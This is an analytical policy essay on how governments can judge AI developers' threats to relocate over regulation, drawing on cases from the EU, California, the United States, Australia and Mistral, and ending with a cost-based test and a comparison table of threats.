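Australia now plans to use its market as a basis for regulating AI developers. Its government has promised a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model causing harm. The offence would not require proof that someone intended a breach. Legislation is due in 2027.

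The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, also recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". Local staff would be easier to question, and a company with a large site would have more to lose. But a small research office in Sydney would probably not hold the records of an agent run from California. The recommendation also conflicts with the tougher line on data centres, since a developer that expects the government to delay its permits after every incident has less reason to build in Australia.

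## Judging whether a developer could leave, and what the threat is worth

A government that tightens its rules may worry that developers will take their offices, data centres or products elsewhere. Developers know this, and since 2023 they have warned several times that regulation would drive AI work out of a state, a country or a continent.

### Four warnings and what followed

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused the EU of overregulating AI and warned that the company might pull ChatGPT out of Europe. Two days later he wrote that it had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said lawmakers would not be "blackmailed by American companies" (The Decoder, 2023). The EU adopted the Act a year later, and OpenAI still sells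 there.

The second warning concerned SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving made no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. A year later Newsom signed SB 53.

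In March 2025, OpenAI and Google warned the US government that the whole country would fall behind, but neither threatened to move. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law.

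The last case came closest to a real plan. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" way to save their restructuring, according to SFist (2025). The company denied planning to leave. The Decoder notes that investors could have withdrawn if the restructuring had failed. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan and had secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay. OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general also lets him hire experts to review any proposed move, at the expense of OpenAI's nonprofit. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

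Leaving would not have helped OpenAI much in any case. Delaware's attorney general would have kept her power over the nonprofit wherever it had its offices, and a dispute about moving charitable assets out of California could have delayed the funding OpenAI needed.

No company moved after any of these warnings, and only the warning about SB 1047 came before a clear win for the industry. Nobody can say how much the fear that companies would leave influenced Newsom. Companies may also make more effective threats in private, so the public record probably understates their influence.

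### Whether the United States would let a developer go

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the Californian AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that threats to leave the country are mostly empty. To escape the American government, a developer would have to move its chips, money, staff and models abroad, and the president could stop most of that without asking Congress.

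The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which goods and technology need a licence to leave the United States. Shipping a company's own chips to a foreign data centre counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

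A frontier developer could abandon whatever it couldn't move, but it would lose its American bank accounts, investors and cloud providers. Any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would turn it away too. It could not leave secretly, because hundreds or thousands of staff would have to move. It would also need to move millions of chips, and smugglers typically handle a few thousand at a time.

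The argument about chips needs some adjustment, because developers rent much of their computing. Export law has traditionally treated shipping a chip as an export, but not renting out time on one. Readers of the essay pointed out that a developer could therefore move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. But the American government could pressure the data centres' owners, so the developer would gain little independence.

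One reader also doubted that export rules covered model weights. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic has made that objection largely moot. Although the letter's legality is still disputed, a company in the middle of a move could not wait for a court to decide. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklist took at least five months to reach final rulings.

IEEPA looks more vulnerable in court because it requires a foreign threat, and a company fleeing American regulation is a domestic problem. Officials could argue that the threat is a foreign government gaining control of the models, and courts have usually accepted presidents' declarations of emergency. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. The exemption generally does not cover information that export rules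 control, so officials would probably use IEEPA together with those rules. Redwood Research argues that the recent ruling against Trump's tariffs is different because tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a departure would be an outright restriction.

The government would also have to want to stop the company from leaving. Readers objected that the same government lets Nvidia sell chips to China and supports data centres in the Gulf. The essay's answer is that those sales earn money for American companies and that officials can end them later but cannot easily force a company to come back. This is a fair distinction, and the speed of the June letter suggests that officials would not hesitate for long.

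A slow departure would be harder to stop. A developer could open laboratories in London and Toronto, rent data centres in Norway and the Gulf, and move its senior researchers over five years without any single step looking like leaving. Google moved control of Gemini from London to California in much this way, and Britain had no purchase to review. Redwood Research expects a political backlash against such a plan and thinks it would remain difficult to stop depending on American banks and cloud companies. But the United States has dropped the rule that would have made American companies keep at least half of their computing at home. Gradual expansion could therefore weaken the American government's control over the developer, though a five-year plan is of little use as a threat against a bill due for a vote next month.

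People can leave most easily. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral, and the American government did not object. They could not take their employers' models or computers, so they had to raise money and start again. A government has much less to block when a founder goes abroad before starting a company, and many Chinese founders may draw the same lesson from Manus.

A government that can keep a company from leaving cannot necessarily run it. According to the essay, a president cannot seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that once allowed such seizures have expired.

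### How financing makes leaving harder

Raising money in a place ties a developer to it. Anthropic owes most of its $518 billion of computing commitments whether or not it moves, and its main suppliers are American. If it registered a new parent company in Ireland, it would still owe Google and Broadcom the same money, and the US government could still control what they supply.

A U.S. stock market listing also ties a company to the United States. A company that moved its headquarters abroad could keep trading on Nasdaq, but the Securities and Exchange Commission would still regulate it. If Americans held most of its votes and it still ran the business from the United States, it would have to file the same reports as an American company.

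American tax law limits the benefit of moving a company's legal seat abroad. If the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, and the company does little of its business in the new country, the parent is still taxed as an American company. Congress wrote this rule in 2004 to discourage companies from moving to places like Bermuda only on paper.

Ordinary shareholders are less able than these rules to keep a company from moving. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes on most matters, so public investors probably could not vote down a move. They could sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and would reduce the value of employees' shares.

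These ties are much weaker for Mistral. It has no listing, its investors come from several countries, and it is much smaller. France can review a foreign takeover, but it cannot cut Mistral off from Nvidia's chips or from the dollar. Redwood Research's argument depends on US powers that most host countries lack, so a European government should take its own developer's threat to leave more seriously than Washington needs to.

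### When the host needs the developer

The same money can also make a government reluctant to act. Index funds have to buy Anthropic's shares this month, and asset managers have put retirement savings into its private funding rounds. Suppose AI developers make up 2 percent of a stock index and their suppliers, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, another 30 percent. If an order to halt training cut the developers' shares by half and the suppliers' by a fifth, the index would fall by 7 percent, and a saver with $200,000 in it would lose $14,000. Most of that loss would come from the suppliers, so a government can have reason to hesitate even if its developers are private.

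Altman seems to expect public shareholders to make caution harder. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

American politicians used little of their power in September 2026, after a run of safety failures. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, citing China, and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the fears "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump then got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord, which he called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and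 independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves.

These events fit the idea that a host becomes too dependent to regulate, but the politicians mostly cited the race with China instead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi, although the White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In June, the same administration had made Anthropic switch off its best models without much apparent concern for investors, but Anthropic was still private then. A similar order now would cut the value of millions of people's savings in a day, and nobody yet knows how officials would weigh that loss.

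### Developers that ask for rules

Some developers are asking for stricter rules, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to leave. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and government power to block releases. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

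In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks it would be unworkable and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

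*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

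The accusation has some merit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and argues that the industry should not set its own pace. Sacks also objected in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller companies over time. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by adding a revenue test like the one in SB 53.

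A rule can help the leading company and still reduce danger, so a company's motives are a poor basis for judging its proposal. An adviser can ask instead whether the rule would bind the company that proposed it. Anthropic has one of the strongest models, so a waiting period would bind it at least as much as anyone else, whereas an expensive licence would mostly hurt smaller rivals.

The November 2026 elections may change what Congress is willing to do. Before the vote, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". Democrats then won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few races outside local contests, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It thinks strong AI legislation has become much more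 likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Even when a country's savings depend on the AI industry, politicians may fear voters who dislike its leaders more than they fear a fall in the stock market.

### When competition between governments lowers standards

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep businesses. American company law is the classic case. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that Delaware had won companies' registrations by favouring managers over shareholders, and that states were therefore racing to the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition could raise standards, because investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, which would push its managers towards states with better law.

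Winter's argument works only for harms that investors bear. The share price will reflect bad governance that costs shareholders money, but if an AI agent damages a hospital in another country, shareholders may lose little or nothing and so have little or no reason to demand a legal seat with stricter rules. Competition is therefore most likely to lower safety standards when the company can move easily, the rule applies only to companies based in the country, and much of the harm falls on people elsewhere.

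Competition does less damage when a rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, because a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. The EU's AI Act works this way, and so do its new product liability rules, which start on 9 December. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers liability to an approval system. Relocating gives a company little protection from liability in the country where the harm happens, though a foreign victim can find that liability difficult to enforce.

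Governments face a trade-off, according to Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025). If they regulate separately, companies can exploit the differences or face a costly patchwork of rules. If they try to agree, their interests conflict. He expects countries with similar interests to form clubs, but he also expects pressure towards isolation. A club could make a developer's threat to leave much weaker, since a developer that moved from one member to another would face the same rules.

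The argument about a race with China does not depend on a company moving. Abiri rejects it because leads in AI don't last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so giving up safety rules would bring only a brief advantage. But a small gap can also be a reason to give up the rules, because a country that slows down could lose its lead quickly.

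The best Chinese models were three to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026, so Amodei's waiting period of two to three months could use up between a quarter and all of the American lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei would keep the chip export controls, which should slow those developers down. How much of the lead would be lost therefore depends partly on how well the controls work.

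### A test for a threat to leave

A company gains from leaving only if the rules it escapes cost more than the move:

gain from leaving = cost of the rules it would escape − cost of moving − value of what it would lose

Suppose a new safety law would cost a developer $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. Half of that $1 billion comes from duties that apply to anyone selling in the country, so moving would save only $500 million. Moving would also cost $300 million and lose the company government contracts worth $400 million in profit. Leaving would make the company $200 million worse off, so a threat to leave is probably a bluff, unless managers expect much harsher rules later.

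| Threat | Would leaving escape the rules? | What the company would lose | How seriously to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops selling in the EU (2023) | Yes, mostly | Its European customers, to rivals | Little, but it could delay single products |
| Engineers leave California over SB 1047 (2024) | No, if their company still sold there | Nearby investors and colleagues | Little |
| OpenAI moves its headquarters out of California (2025) | Only in part | Time, while investors waited | Little |
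| A US developer leaves the United States | Only if it also gave up American suppliers | Chips, cloud services, banks and investors | Very little |
| Mistral moves to the United States (hypothetical) | From French law, but not from EU market rules | Public investors and customers who want a European supplier | More than the others |

The calculation is least reliable for a young company, which has few contracts to break and little to move. European startups that left usually did so within a few years of their founding, so a government could lose a company before anyone expected it to become a frontier developer.

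A company's preparations to leave are better evidence of its intentions than its public statements. A company that means to leave will set up a foreign parent, ask tax authorities how they would treat the transfer of its patents, sign leases abroad, or stop hiring senior staff at home. An adviser can ask the company about each of these steps and about which clause of the law it objects to. If the company would still have to follow that clause after moving, its threat to leave gives the government little reason to change the clause.
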